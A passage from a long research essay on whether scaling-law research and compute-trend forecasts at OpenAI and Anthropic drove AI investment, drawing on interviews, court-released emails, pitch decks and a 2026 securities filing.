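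Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, 93 months after AlphaGo Zero was published in October 2017. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months over that period, it would have doubled 27.35 times, growing by a factor of about 170 million to 2.8 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

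| Starting point | Doubling time | Extrapolation to July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3.4 months | 2.8 × 10^31 FLOP | 55,000 times larger |
| OpenAI's trend line at the end of 2021, as Lohn and Musser drew it | 3.4 months | 5 × 10^29 FLOP | 1,000 times larger |
| Sevilla and colleagues' trend for large models, early 2022 | 9.9 months | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 35 times smaller |

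The first two results differ so much because AlphaGo Zero was well above OpenAI's fitted line. Even the lower result is a thousand times too high. The slower trend gives a result that is too low, because growth sped up again after 2022. Compute for the largest models rose only about fivefold from AlphaGo Zero to early 2022, when Sevilla and colleagues' trend stood at 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and then about 600-fold to Grok 4. ChatGPT came out near the start of the second period, which fits the view that products drove the spending. But OpenAI released GPT-4 only four months after ChatGPT, and must have committed the money for it before ChatGPT came out.

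Training Grok 4 took about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days of compute, close to Carey's median estimate for simulating a brain through childhood. The model arrived more than three years after the 2018 trend would have reached that amount.

Later forecasters used lower growth rates and expected growth to last longer. Epoch AI, which continued Sevilla and colleagues' work with three times as much data, estimated that training compute was growing four to five times a year. Scharre (2024) used Epoch AI's figures in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could be training models with about a thousand times GPT-4's compute, and that private companies could pay for all of it. He told policymakers to prepare for much more powerful AI and recommended compute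 as a basis for regulation, two years after Lohn and Musser had told them that growth in compute would soon slow.

### Who cited the analysis, and who acted on it

The technology news site Synced (2018) reported on OpenAI's post within a day, on 17 May, and included sceptical comments. Will Knight of *MIT Technology Review* doubted that AI's abilities would always advance in step with computing power, and another commentator thought OpenAI had things backwards, because "techies love playing with bigger toys". By July, according to Carey, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a US House of Representatives committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology. Garfinkel reports that Brockman also used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible.

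The addendum drew a second round of attention. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, repeated the 3.4-month figure in its 2019 edition. Hao (2019), in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster…*, covered the addendum for *MIT Technology Review*. Two weeks later an investing blog reposted part of her article and added "NVDA", the stock symbol of the chipmaker Nvidia, to the headline, connecting the growth in computing power to chip sales. We don't know whether any reader bought Nvidia shares.

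Each of these citations shows that somebody had seen the figure, and a few show a change of belief. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post, says that the analysis "blew me away" and at first seemed to be evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought, but its writer had no training budget to approve. Much of the serious discussion also took place among people who already worried about AI, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought. Carey, Garfinkel, and Sevilla and colleagues all thanked Hernandez, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with AI risk, funded Sevilla as well as Scharre's report.

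OpenAI itself is the best candidate for a decision-maker that acted on the trend. Wink (2025), in *Empire of AI*, a set of reading notes on Karen Hao's book of that name, records that the company had an "OpenAI Law", modelled on Moore's law, which it wanted to follow "maniacally", and that this law later grew into the scaling laws. If OpenAI's leaders treated the trend as a target, the study helped guide their spending as well as describing it. But they probably already believed in the value of compute, since doubters would have been unlikely to adopt such a target. They also fell short of the target. Lohn and Musser estimate that the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release should have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days, more than five times as much as GPT-3 did.

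According to Wink's notes, Microsoft made the most important outside investment of the period for a different reason. A demonstration of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was enough to persuade Bill Gates to approve it. This is a second-hand summary of a complicated negotiation, and a forecast may have helped to get Microsoft interested in the first place.

If OpenAI's post had raised training budgets across the field, growth in training compute should have sped up after it appeared. Sevilla and colleagues divided their data at December 2017, five months before the post was published. Compute for ordinary systems doubled every 4.5 months before that date and every 4.2 months after it, a difference well within the margin of error. For the largest systems, the doubling time lengthened from 3.0 months to 8.7. AlphaGo Zero had set a very high starting point for that later period, and the slowdown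 might have been worse without the post. A small effect could also be undetectable in these data. But a large effect on training budgets between 2018 and early 2022 is hard to reconcile with these figures.

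## Insiders' accounts of why OpenAI studied scaling laws

OpenAI's 2018 post on training compute gave safety as a reason to pay attention to the trend, but the scaling-law paper of January 2020 did not. The people involved have explained their motives elsewhere, mostly after several of them had left to found Anthropic. Anthropic sells large models and has an interest in presenting the early work as a safety project. A few statements from 2019 and 2020 deserve more weight because they predate the company.

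### The Foresight team in 2020

In May 2020, the month of the GPT-3 paper, the careers charity 80,000 Hours published an interview with Danny Hernandez, co-author of the 2018 post. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) introduces him as a researcher on OpenAI's Foresight team, "one of the safety teams". Hernandez counted the scaling-law paper among Foresight's work. He also described three other safety teams. Reflection, under Paul Christiano, worked on getting AI systems to do what people really want, Clarity tried to understand what happens inside a model, and a third team studied how a system can explore the world without doing damage.

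He said the team's work should inform research agendas, policymakers, people deciding whether to work on AI, and people in industry. He did not mention investors, though "people in industry" presumably includes some who set budgets. Elsewhere in the interview, he discussed investment only as something to measure. Private investment in AI start-ups had risen from about $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, which he took as a sign that investors expected larger profits.

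Hernandez wanted measurements because he thought people were talking past each other. Some said AI was the most important technology in the world, while others thought it unscientific to discuss anything except what AI could already do. A politician had no good way to judge between them. He hoped OpenAI's measurements would help, and that governments would start tracking some of the same things, as Jack Clark, the company's policy director, was urging them to.

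He also gave a reason unrelated to safety, which was that the team was "mostly ex-physicists and physicists just want to understand things." Jared Kaplan fits this description. The notes to the Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023) say that he turned to AI to answer fundamental questions about reality, perception and thought. In a talk, Y Combinator's *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025), he credited the discovery of scaling laws to a physicist's habit of asking very simple questions. People on a safety team can also be motivated by curiosity, so the team's place in the company doesn't establish what each member wanted.

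In 2018, the Foresight team had found a way to predict how many computers can usefully work on one training run at once, and that more complex tasks allow more of them. This finding contributes to the science of machine learning, and it is also what someone planning a very large run needs to know. Koehler asked how OpenAI thought about the boundary between safety and capabilities, and Hernandez answered that better prediction "both puts you into a safer space and a more capable space". He thought the two were hard to separate, beyond asking how much effort people were putting into each. So at least one member of the team knew in 2020 that its results would help people build more powerful AI.

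Koehler also raised the worry that faster progress in AI chips would leave less time for safety research. Hernandez replied that a similar argument would count against most AI research. He said it would be wonderful if the world could coordinate well enough to slow AI down, but this seemed so far off that he didn't generally take it into account.

### Human feedback and being taken seriously

Dario Amodei had given a more specific reason in 2019, in an interview that Karen Hao later used in her book *Empire of AI*. In 2017, one of his teams had begun developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the system for outputs that the second model scores highly. The team had tested this by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try it on something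 closer to human values, and needed a language model good enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". OpenAI's first GPT model was too limited, so his safety researchers joined Alec Radford, its developer, in training larger ones.

Anthropic's founders have since given a similar account. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, interviewed two of them in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Dario Amodei said that his group had been betting on "scaling plus safety" while still at OpenAI. He said they studied how scaling works because they expected it to shape both AI progress and the ways of making AI safe.

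The most explicit statement is in a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, which the company released in December 2024. One of them says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. Another adds, and someone confirms, that the scaling work was done within the safety team Amodei had started, because "we thought that forecasting AI trends was important" for getting people to take safety seriously.

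The transcripts do not name the speakers. People quoting the exchange credit Amodei with the remark about RLHF and "Correct", and Chris Olah with the remark about forecasting. The second speaker refers to Amodei by name, so it can't have been Amodei. If it was Olah, he was describing his colleagues' motives, since he worked on interpretability and did not co-write the scaling-law paper.

The transcripts also differ on whom the forecasts were supposed to persuade. In one, forecasting was important "to be able to have us taken seriously". In Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, it was important "to be able to have us take them seriously", which could mean that the researchers needed convincing about the trends. The first wording is more likely correct, because Coconote's version has obvious mishearings elsewhere, such as "recruit sand" for "recruit Sam".

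It matters which motive was stronger, because they have different consequences for investment. A team that needs a better model for RLHF can build it without telling outsiders about scaling laws, but forecasts meant to win respect for safety succeed only if other people read and believe them. One founder says in the same conversation that to care about safety you have to believe AI could become really powerful and really useful. Anyone who comes to believe this has a reason to fund safety research and an equally good reason to invest in AI. If the forecasting motive was real, the team was trying to spread a belief that investors in AI would need.

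The recording includes some evidence for that motive from before Amodei joined OpenAI. The founders recall *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei and Olah helped write at Google, as "almost a kind of political project". One of them talked to about 20 researchers there to build support for it, at a time when few people in the field took safety seriously. People who had recently worked that hard to make safety respectable could well have seen forecasts as another way to do it.

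The founders also say they liked language models because a system trained on human writing would have to absorb a lot of unspoken knowledge about what people value, so "the whole reason" is too strong even on their own account. The RLHF motive also explains some models better than others. According to Big Technology (2025), a newsletter that interviewed Amodei and more than twenty people who know or compete with him, OpenAI had already used RLHF on GPT-2. A safety team that wanted to improve on those results had a reason to want a larger model, but not obviously one more than a hundred times larger.

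### The decision to train GPT-3 at full scale

As part of its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips available for training. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train a single language model. At the time, people called a model large if it was trained on a few dozen chips.

*Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post, puts the computing for GPT-3 at about 500 GPU-years, or the work one chip would do in 500 years. Ten thousand chips could have done it in about 18 days if they worked together without losing efficiency. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its computing for the project, which cost tens of millions of dollars. That cost is higher than Lyzhov's estimate for GPT-3, perhaps because it includes experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run.

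Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 so large would work. Some argued for increasing the size of the models gradually, which they thought would be more measured, scientific and predictable. This is evidence against the theory that scaling laws had removed the doubt, because predictability was supposed to be the laws' main attraction, and these people worked at OpenAI, where Amodei's teams had found them. But the doubts were reasonable. GPT-3 was to be more than a hundred times larger than any model in the 2020 study, so the equations had to hold well beyond the range in which anyone had tested them.

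Amodei won because OpenAI's leaders supported him, and Hao gives a different reason for each leader's support. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to test his own hypothesis about scaling up transformers. Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to make the biggest bet possible. None of these reasons is about safety, and only Sutskever's is about whether scaling works. Altman may have been willing to approve the project without a scaling law, but having one probably helped, since the project took more than half of the company's computing.

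Amodei made a safety argument for scaling to the rest of the company. OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could be dangerous, for example as a source of fake news, and a larger model could be more dangerous. He concluded that this danger was a reason to spend more and scale up as fast as possible, but not to release the resulting model immediately. He expected OpenAI's lead over less careful developers to give it time to make the model safe.

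The plan depended on OpenAI keeping the model to itself, and it failed almost at once. The company published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and began offering access to the model the following month. Hao reports that Amodei and others complained to board members about Altman, who they thought had already decided on the release while letting opponents believe they still had a say. That would fit a sincere plan that others overruled. The plan was also risky for a company whose researchers normally published their results and whose main investor was Microsoft.

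By 2022 Amodei was describing a more cautious rule. He told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic should build the large models it needed for safety work, but should not race ahead or build models much bigger than other organisations had. GPT-3 would have broken this rule. According to its paper, it was ten times larger than any previous language model of its type.

Anthropic has said that the scaling results were only part of the justification for GPT-3, which is credible because Amodei had long believed in scale.

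### The memo about a big blob of compute

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei traced his view to 2014–2017. In his first AI job, building a speech-recognition system at Baidu, he saw steady improvement whenever he added layers to the network, trained it for longer or gave it more data. At first he assumed this was peculiar to speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI began, Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei later saw similar patterns in video games and robotics. Radford's first GPT model convinced him that language was the thing to scale, because a model trained only to predict text needed little extra training to do many other tasks.

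He set out this view in an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described in February 2026 to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential*. It argued that clever new methods matter very little and that only about seven things matter a lot:

- the amount of compute
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
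- a training goal that can keep improving the model as it grows
- two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable

Amodei dates the memo to 2017, but he also says GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. Either way, he wrote the memo before the scaling-law paper. The memo covered robotics and game-playing as well as language, and he gives no safety reason in either interview for having formed the view.

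Amodei's belief in scale and his concern about safety seem to have grown together and reinforced each other. Jack Clark told Big Technology that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes this can't help worrying about safety. This suggests that his belief in scale may have come before much of his concern about safety. But Amodei had joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety, after co-writing the *Concrete Problems* paper.

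He was less certain than the memo's title suggests. He told Patel that in 2019 his confidence was about 50/50, although he thought even this was much higher than other people's. The scaling laws could therefore have changed his mind to some degree. He also seems to have been prepared to take more than half of OpenAI's computing power when he thought scaling had an even chance of leading to human-level AI. He may have been much surer that GPT-3 would beat GPT-2, and the project needed only that to be true to make sense.

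These are a successful executive's memories of having been right early, told years later to an admiring interviewer, and people tend to remember such things in their own favor. But his memories agree with his published work at Baidu, and he doesn't claim that his motive was purely safety, as he would have if he were inventing a flattering story.

### The charge of capabilities research under a safety label

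Remmelt Ellen thinks the safety motive should count for very little. Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, argues that Amodei and his colleagues did capabilities research and called it safety. In his view, someone who wants AI to develop gradually, so that there is time for safety work, has no good reason to publish a paper that draws competitors' attention to faster scaling. He accepts that the scaling laws were scientifically interesting, but says that research on speeding up nuclear fission was too.

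Part of his evidence is how the papers begin. The GPT-3 paper opens with how scale improves performance. The 2017 paper on human feedback opens with how useful the method is and how little human work it took, since people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Ellen contrasts these with a 2021 paper, co-written by Timnit Gebru, then at Google, about how big is too big and what the risks are. This is rather weak evidence about motive, because researchers usually open technical papers with what their methods can do, whatever their private reasons for writing them.

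Ellen's stronger evidence is what the group did over several years. It trained the larger models, worked out how to predict their performance, made them more useful with human feedback, published the methods, and then started a company to compete with OpenAI. By his account, four of Anthropic's seven founders had worked on the scaling-law paper. He acknowledges that his case is one-sided and that he writes as if safety researchers alone had built the GPT models, although Sutskever officially directed the scaling work and Radford and Amodei led it jointly.

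Some people inside OpenAI saw Amodei's focus on safety as a way to take control of the company, according to Big Technology. This accusation came from a bitter internal fight, so it needs as much caution as the founders' account.

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic argues that serious safety research needs large models. It says that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods don't work at all on small models. Researchers also have to learn how safety problems change with model size, and if large models are dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to prove it convincingly. Anthropic also defends RLHF as safety research, because later methods built on it. The company admits that it faces a difficult trade-off, since safety research on large models could hasten the arrival of dangerous systems.

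These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to large models, but weaker reasons to build the world's largest model before anyone else, and they don't support publishing how it was built. Defending GPT-3 itself also requires arguing that someone else would soon have built a similar model with less care. Ellen denies this, pointing out that Google and others hesitated even after GPT-3. Those companies' behaviour is better evidence on this point than anyone's stated motives.

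Some of the disagreement is about what "safety" means. Ellen defines it as limiting a system's potential for harm, and training a more powerful general model hardly counts under that definition. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that a large model is more like infrastructure, such as a computing cluster or an office, and that the direction of the work depends on what researchers do with it. But unlike renting an office, training a large model can persuade competitors to train larger ones, an effect his comparison leaves out.

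### The hardware overhang argument

Another defence of early scaling is that speeding up AI can be good for safety. Suppose chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful while developers go on training small models. A gap opens between the compute they use and the compute they could afford, called a hardware overhang. If developers are using a thousandth of what they could afford when someone shows that scale works, they can quickly make models with a thousand times the compute. Society would then face a jump in AI ability with little warning. Scaling up early would close the gap in smaller steps, so people could study each generation of models before the next one arrived.

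Paul Christiano has written that this was a fairly common argument at OpenAI in its early days, and a common motivation. In hindsight he thinks the effect was real, and he guesses that it did more good than all the extra safety research people would have done if AI had been progressing more slowly five years earlier. Altman made a related case in his 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond", where he preferred that powerful AI arrive early and gradually, partly because there would be less of an overhang. Christiano defends RLHF similarly, arguing that without it people would have underestimated the models for longer and then discovered their abilities more abruptly.

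The gap was large in 2020. *Are we in an AI overhang?* estimates that GPT-3 needed about $5 million worth of V100 chips running for a year, roughly 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in one quarter. GPT-3 therefore used up very little of the overhang itself, and could close the gap only if it led others to pay for much larger models sooner than they otherwise would have. Anyone who credits early scaling with reducing the overhang is also saying that it brought investment forward.

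Ellen objects that the supply of chips is not fixed. When OpenAI needed more computing, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia made more chips, so early scaling increased the amount of hardware as well as the share of it in use. He adds that the argument would suit someone who just wants to go fast equally well. Altman, who had warned about an overhang, later asked investors in the United Arab Emirates to pay for a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, which would tend to create an overhang.

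The objection is strong over several years but weaker over a few months, because new chip factories take a long time to build, while a company can decide to train a larger model almost overnight. The outcome depends on how much of the later chip production would have happened anyway for other uses, such as video games and ordinary cloud computing, which neither Christiano nor Ellen estimates. Christiano's claim also rests on a comparison with a world in which AI progressed more slowly, and he says his view of that world is a guess.

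## Scaling forecasts in the fundraising of safety-focused laboratories

Fundraising documents show the reasons a company gave investors, and an investor's internal emails show the reasons its managers gave one another. Neither proves which reason decided the investment. But if scaling research guided investment, these records should include forecasts of what a larger model could do, preferably from before the company had products to sell.

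### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI on 22 July 2019, six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, so the published paper can't have influenced the deal. Unpublished results might have, since Microsoft did technical checks before signing and some of Kaplan's team have said they developed the laws during 2019. Many of the internal documents became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of them, but they are a partial record because Musk's side chose them to support his case.

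Microsoft had already turned OpenAI down once, after Musk and Sam Altman asked in 2017 for a huge amount of computing to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Altman told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI", but Microsoft's cloud division worked out the cost and refused. According to PC Gamer, Nadella told colleagues in January 2018 that Musk thought OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, replied that he was "highly skeptical". Sherwood News reported in *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) that a large part of the remaining case for helping OpenAI was to keep it away from Amazon.

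These executives had heard a very short timeline from someone as famous as Musk, and it didn't make them spend. But he gave no measurements to support his prediction, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would have treated a scaling law.

Eighteen months later the same people backed the $1 billion deal. An email exchange from June 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), explains much of the change. Scott wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading AI laboratories while they were competing to win games. He began to take them seriously when they used the same infrastructure for language models. Microsoft took about six months to train its own copy of the 340-million-parameter version of BERT, Google's language model, even though it already had the design. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Google Search had just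 gained 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted the deal.

Scott clearly thought scale was valuable. He had learned this from a competitor's products and from his own company's trouble copying one of them, BERT, which was not a safety project. The visible parts of the email contain no forecast of what a larger model would achieve, but large parts are redacted and could contain one.

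In the same month, Scott and Hood formally asked Microsoft's board for the money. In their memo, which GeekWire described when Scott testified in 2026, they argued that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to catch up safely on its own. They also argued that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure revenue than from any share of OpenAI's profits. Fortune (2019) reported that, under the deal, OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure. A company that sells computing can earn something from a large training run even if the resulting model disappoints, so it has a reason to invest that doesn't depend on a scaling law.

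Nadella's testimony better supports the idea that research guided investment. He said he and Scott chose OpenAI because its work on transformers and large language models looked more promising than other approaches. Amodei's safety researchers had helped train GPT-2, so this supports the weak form of the claim, that their work steered money towards language models. But Nadella gave this explanation years after ChatGPT had made the choice look wise.

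### The demonstration for Bill Gates

In Karen Hao's account, Gates was the last important doubter. OpenAI's game-playing and its robotic hand hadn't impressed him. He wanted an AI research assistant that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. Some OpenAI researchers thought a larger GPT-2, trained on more data and on tasks closer to what he had in mind, might at least make him neutral. They showed him one in Seattle in April 2019, and Hao writes that it swayed him just enough for the deal to go through.

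Nadella remembers Gates's position differently, testifying that Gates clearly wanted Microsoft to build its own AI and that Nadella and Scott drove the decision to invest. Both accounts could be true if the demonstration led Gates to stop opposing the investment. It doesn't seem to have convinced him of scaling. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a draft book co-written by Nadella about a dinner in August 2022, where Altman showed Gates and others a version of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4. According to the draft, Gates had long wanted a capable AI assistant but had voiced scepticism about this way of building one.

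Gates could also judge the 2019 model by what he saw it do, without believing any forecast about the next one. Still, a somewhat larger model that works noticeably better is some evidence that scaling works. OpenAI's researchers had made that model larger because they expected it to do better, so scaling helped to win the investment at least indirectly.

### Microsoft's later money

Microsoft wanted sales before making its next large investment. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told staff they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to secure up to $10 billion more. Negotiations began in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and Microsoft announced the deal in January 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular.

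GeekWire and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describe a memo to Microsoft's board that month, which put the return on a total of $13 billion at $92 billion. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, OpenAI's contracts capped Microsoft's returns at 20 times the first $1 billion, 6 times a further $2 billion in 2021 and, initially, 6 times the $10 billion. Those caps of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion add up to exactly $92 billion. The memo's figure was apparently the most that the contracts allowed. It probably wasn't a forecast of AI's value, and we can't infer from it how quickly Microsoft expected AI to improve.

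### Anthropic's first investors

In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Anjney Midha, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spoke on stage with Dario Amodei about Anthropic's beginnings. Midha recalled that about three years earlier, Amodei and a co-founder had phoned him to say they were starting a company and could probably get by with "like $500". He assumed they meant $500,000, which he thought he could find somewhere, but Amodei told him they meant $500 million.

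Midha, an investor, didn't say what reason they had given, but the sum implies a plan to train very large models, because research on small ones doesn't cost that much. He then asked Amodei why the early scaling-law experiments had given him so much confidence "when everybody else thought that was crazy talk". Amodei attributed his confidence to the behaviour of GPT-2. Some people saw only its terrible translations, but he saw that it had picked up the pattern from a few examples, and could see no reason why making it larger would stop helping.

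Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had funded work on AI risk for years, led Anthropic's first round in May 2021, which raised about a quarter of the $500 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud, led the second round in April 2022. At the time, he was a major funder of effective altruism.

Both men already took the dangers of AI seriously, which suggests that forecasts can lead to spending for reasons other than profit. Someone who expects powerful AI soon has a reason to fund a safety laboratory. If the laboratory then says that its safety research requires very large models, the money also pays for capabilities. Tallinn acknowledged this problem in 2023, when he told the news site Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that funding another AI laboratory was also a form of proliferation.

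### The 2023 pitch deck

By the spring of 2023 Anthropic was pitching to ordinary technology investors. TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck for Anthropic's third main funding round and reported its contents that April. Anthropic planned a model called Claude-Next that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. It estimated that training would take about 10^25 FLOP and that it would need to spend $1 billion over the next 18 months. It said such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and it believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

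The pitch is persuasive because an investor can see how much money goes in, how much compute it buys, roughly when the model will arrive and what it should be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues had described this "de-risking" a year earlier, and here a company used it in pitching its own shares.

A scaling law supports only part of the schedule. It gives reasonable grounds for predicting the loss of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. By Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, a model of 280 billion parameters trained on 5.9 trillion tokens would use about that much compute and have a loss of about 1.85. The equation predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, so roughly 17 times as much compute reduces the loss by less than 5%. That reduction may matter a great deal, but the equation doesn't convert it into "ten times more capable", and there was no agreed scale of capability for checking the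 claim. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which had come out the month before TechCrunch's report, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the figure in the deck. Anthropic would have needed better methods as well as more compute to make a model ten times more capable than GPT-4.

Investors normally gain something by waiting, since chips get cheaper and they can see how other people's investments turn out. The claim about pulling ahead matters because a lasting lead removes that gain. In an example with invented numbers, a place among the leading companies is worth $20 billion, and a company that spends $1 billion now has a 20% chance of getting one. The expected value of investing is $4 billion, or $3 billion after the cost. If the company waits a year, the same computing costs only $700 million.

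- If early leaders don't keep their advantage, the chance is still 20%, and waiting is worth $3.3 billion. The investor should wait.
- If early leaders pull away and the chance falls to 5%, waiting is worth only $300 million. The investor should pay now.

The case for urgency depends on an early lead lasting, and scaling laws don't imply that it will. On the published curves, a latecomer who trains with the same compute and methods gets the same loss, usually at a lower price. A lead can last only if something else sustains it, such as revenue that pays for the next model, better data, or AI that speeds up the company's own research.

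Anthropic's prediction concerned the period after the 2025 and 2026 models, so it is too early to say whether it was right. Before then, a company could start late and still compete. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 it had trained Grok 4 with about 50 times the compute given in Anthropic's deck. The leaders also seem vulnerable to competition from one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026.

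The round closed in May 2023 at $450 million, less than half of the deck's estimate of what Claude-Next would need. That autumn, Amazon promised up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. Both sell computing to Anthropic, so they had the same additional reason to invest that Hood had seen in OpenAI.

In September 2023 Amodei gave a similar schedule in public, in a conversation with Midha before an audience of start-up founders at an event run by investors. The most expensive models then cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected models costing about $1 billion in 2024 and several billion, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025. This was too fast, since in 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* still put a leading run at about $500 million, although Amodei may have been counting more than the computing for the final run. He also said that the biggest factor in future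 progress was that "more money is being poured into it".

### What Anthropic told investors as its sales grew

Anthropic's announcements of some of its main rounds show how the emphasis shifted:

| Round | Amount | Led by | What the announcement emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Research on more reliable and steerable AI |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Infrastructure for studying the safety of large models |
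| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | Dependable products and safety research |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ | Annualised revenue up from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC and Coatue | Annualised revenue of $14 billion |

The investors' own explanations followed the same pattern. When ICONIQ led the 2025 round, its partner Divesh Makan praised Anthropic's research, technological leadership and attention to customers, and expressed confidence in its values. Investors write such statements for publicity and are unlikely to mention motives such as fear of missing out. Still, fast-growing sales are an obvious reason to invest in a company, and there is little reason to look for the explanation in a paper from 2020.

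Sales can't explain the 2023 round so easily. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis of the company's accounts written by ChatGPT, puts Anthropic's revenue that year at only $41 million. By Epoch AI's figures, the company spent more than ten times as much on computing. Investors were paying mostly for future growth, and they had little to go on besides the pitch deck's schedule, the founders' record with GPT-3, and the success of ChatGPT, which had shown that people wanted this kind of product. The strong form of the claim fits 2023 better than any later year, but even then the schedule was not the only reason to invest.

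By 2026 the forecasts that mattered were about revenue. According to Augment's market commentary *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic told investors that it had taken in $4.8 billion in the first quarter and expected $10.9 billion in the second, with an operating profit of $559 million. Hetzscholdt's analysis puts the actual second-quarter figures at about $11.6 billion in revenue and $974 million in operating profit. Investors could check this forecast within months, which was not possible for a forecast of AI "ten times more capable".

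### The 2026 securities filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A company files an S-1 to describe its business and risks before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Buyers can sue over misleading statements in it, so the company must choose its words more carefully than in a pitch deck. Lawyers also draft much of the text to protect the company, so the filing is a better source for financial facts than for what the managers believe.

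Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks it will need more. That equals about twelve years of sales at the rate of its third-quarter revenue, which was $16.8 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that revenue now exceeds the cost of computing, so Anthropic can pay its current bills, but the commitments make sense only if sales keep growing very fast.

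The share price depends on the same belief. Before the filing, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion needed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate. PitchBook added that no disclosure could confirm this half of the case for the valuation. Buyers are therefore still paying for a forecast, which presumably assumes in part that larger models will keep getting more useful, but they can now judge it against several years of sales.

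Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The plan revives the 2023 deck's idea of a lasting lead and adds a mechanism that scaling laws lacked. If a better model speeds up the work on its successor, a company that is ahead may be able to stay ahead. The plan is also close to what people who worry about AI have long considered most dangerous. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters, although Parekh counts 94 pages of risks. Companies tend to list hazards for which someone might sue them, and shareholders are unlikely to sue over human extinction.

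### Altman's three observations and a laboratory that doubted scaling

The most compact version of the scaling pitch is by Altman. He published a short essay, "Three Observations", in February 2025, when newspapers were reporting that OpenAI was in talks to raise up to $40 billion. He observed that:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. One could apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money and get "continuous and predictable gains".
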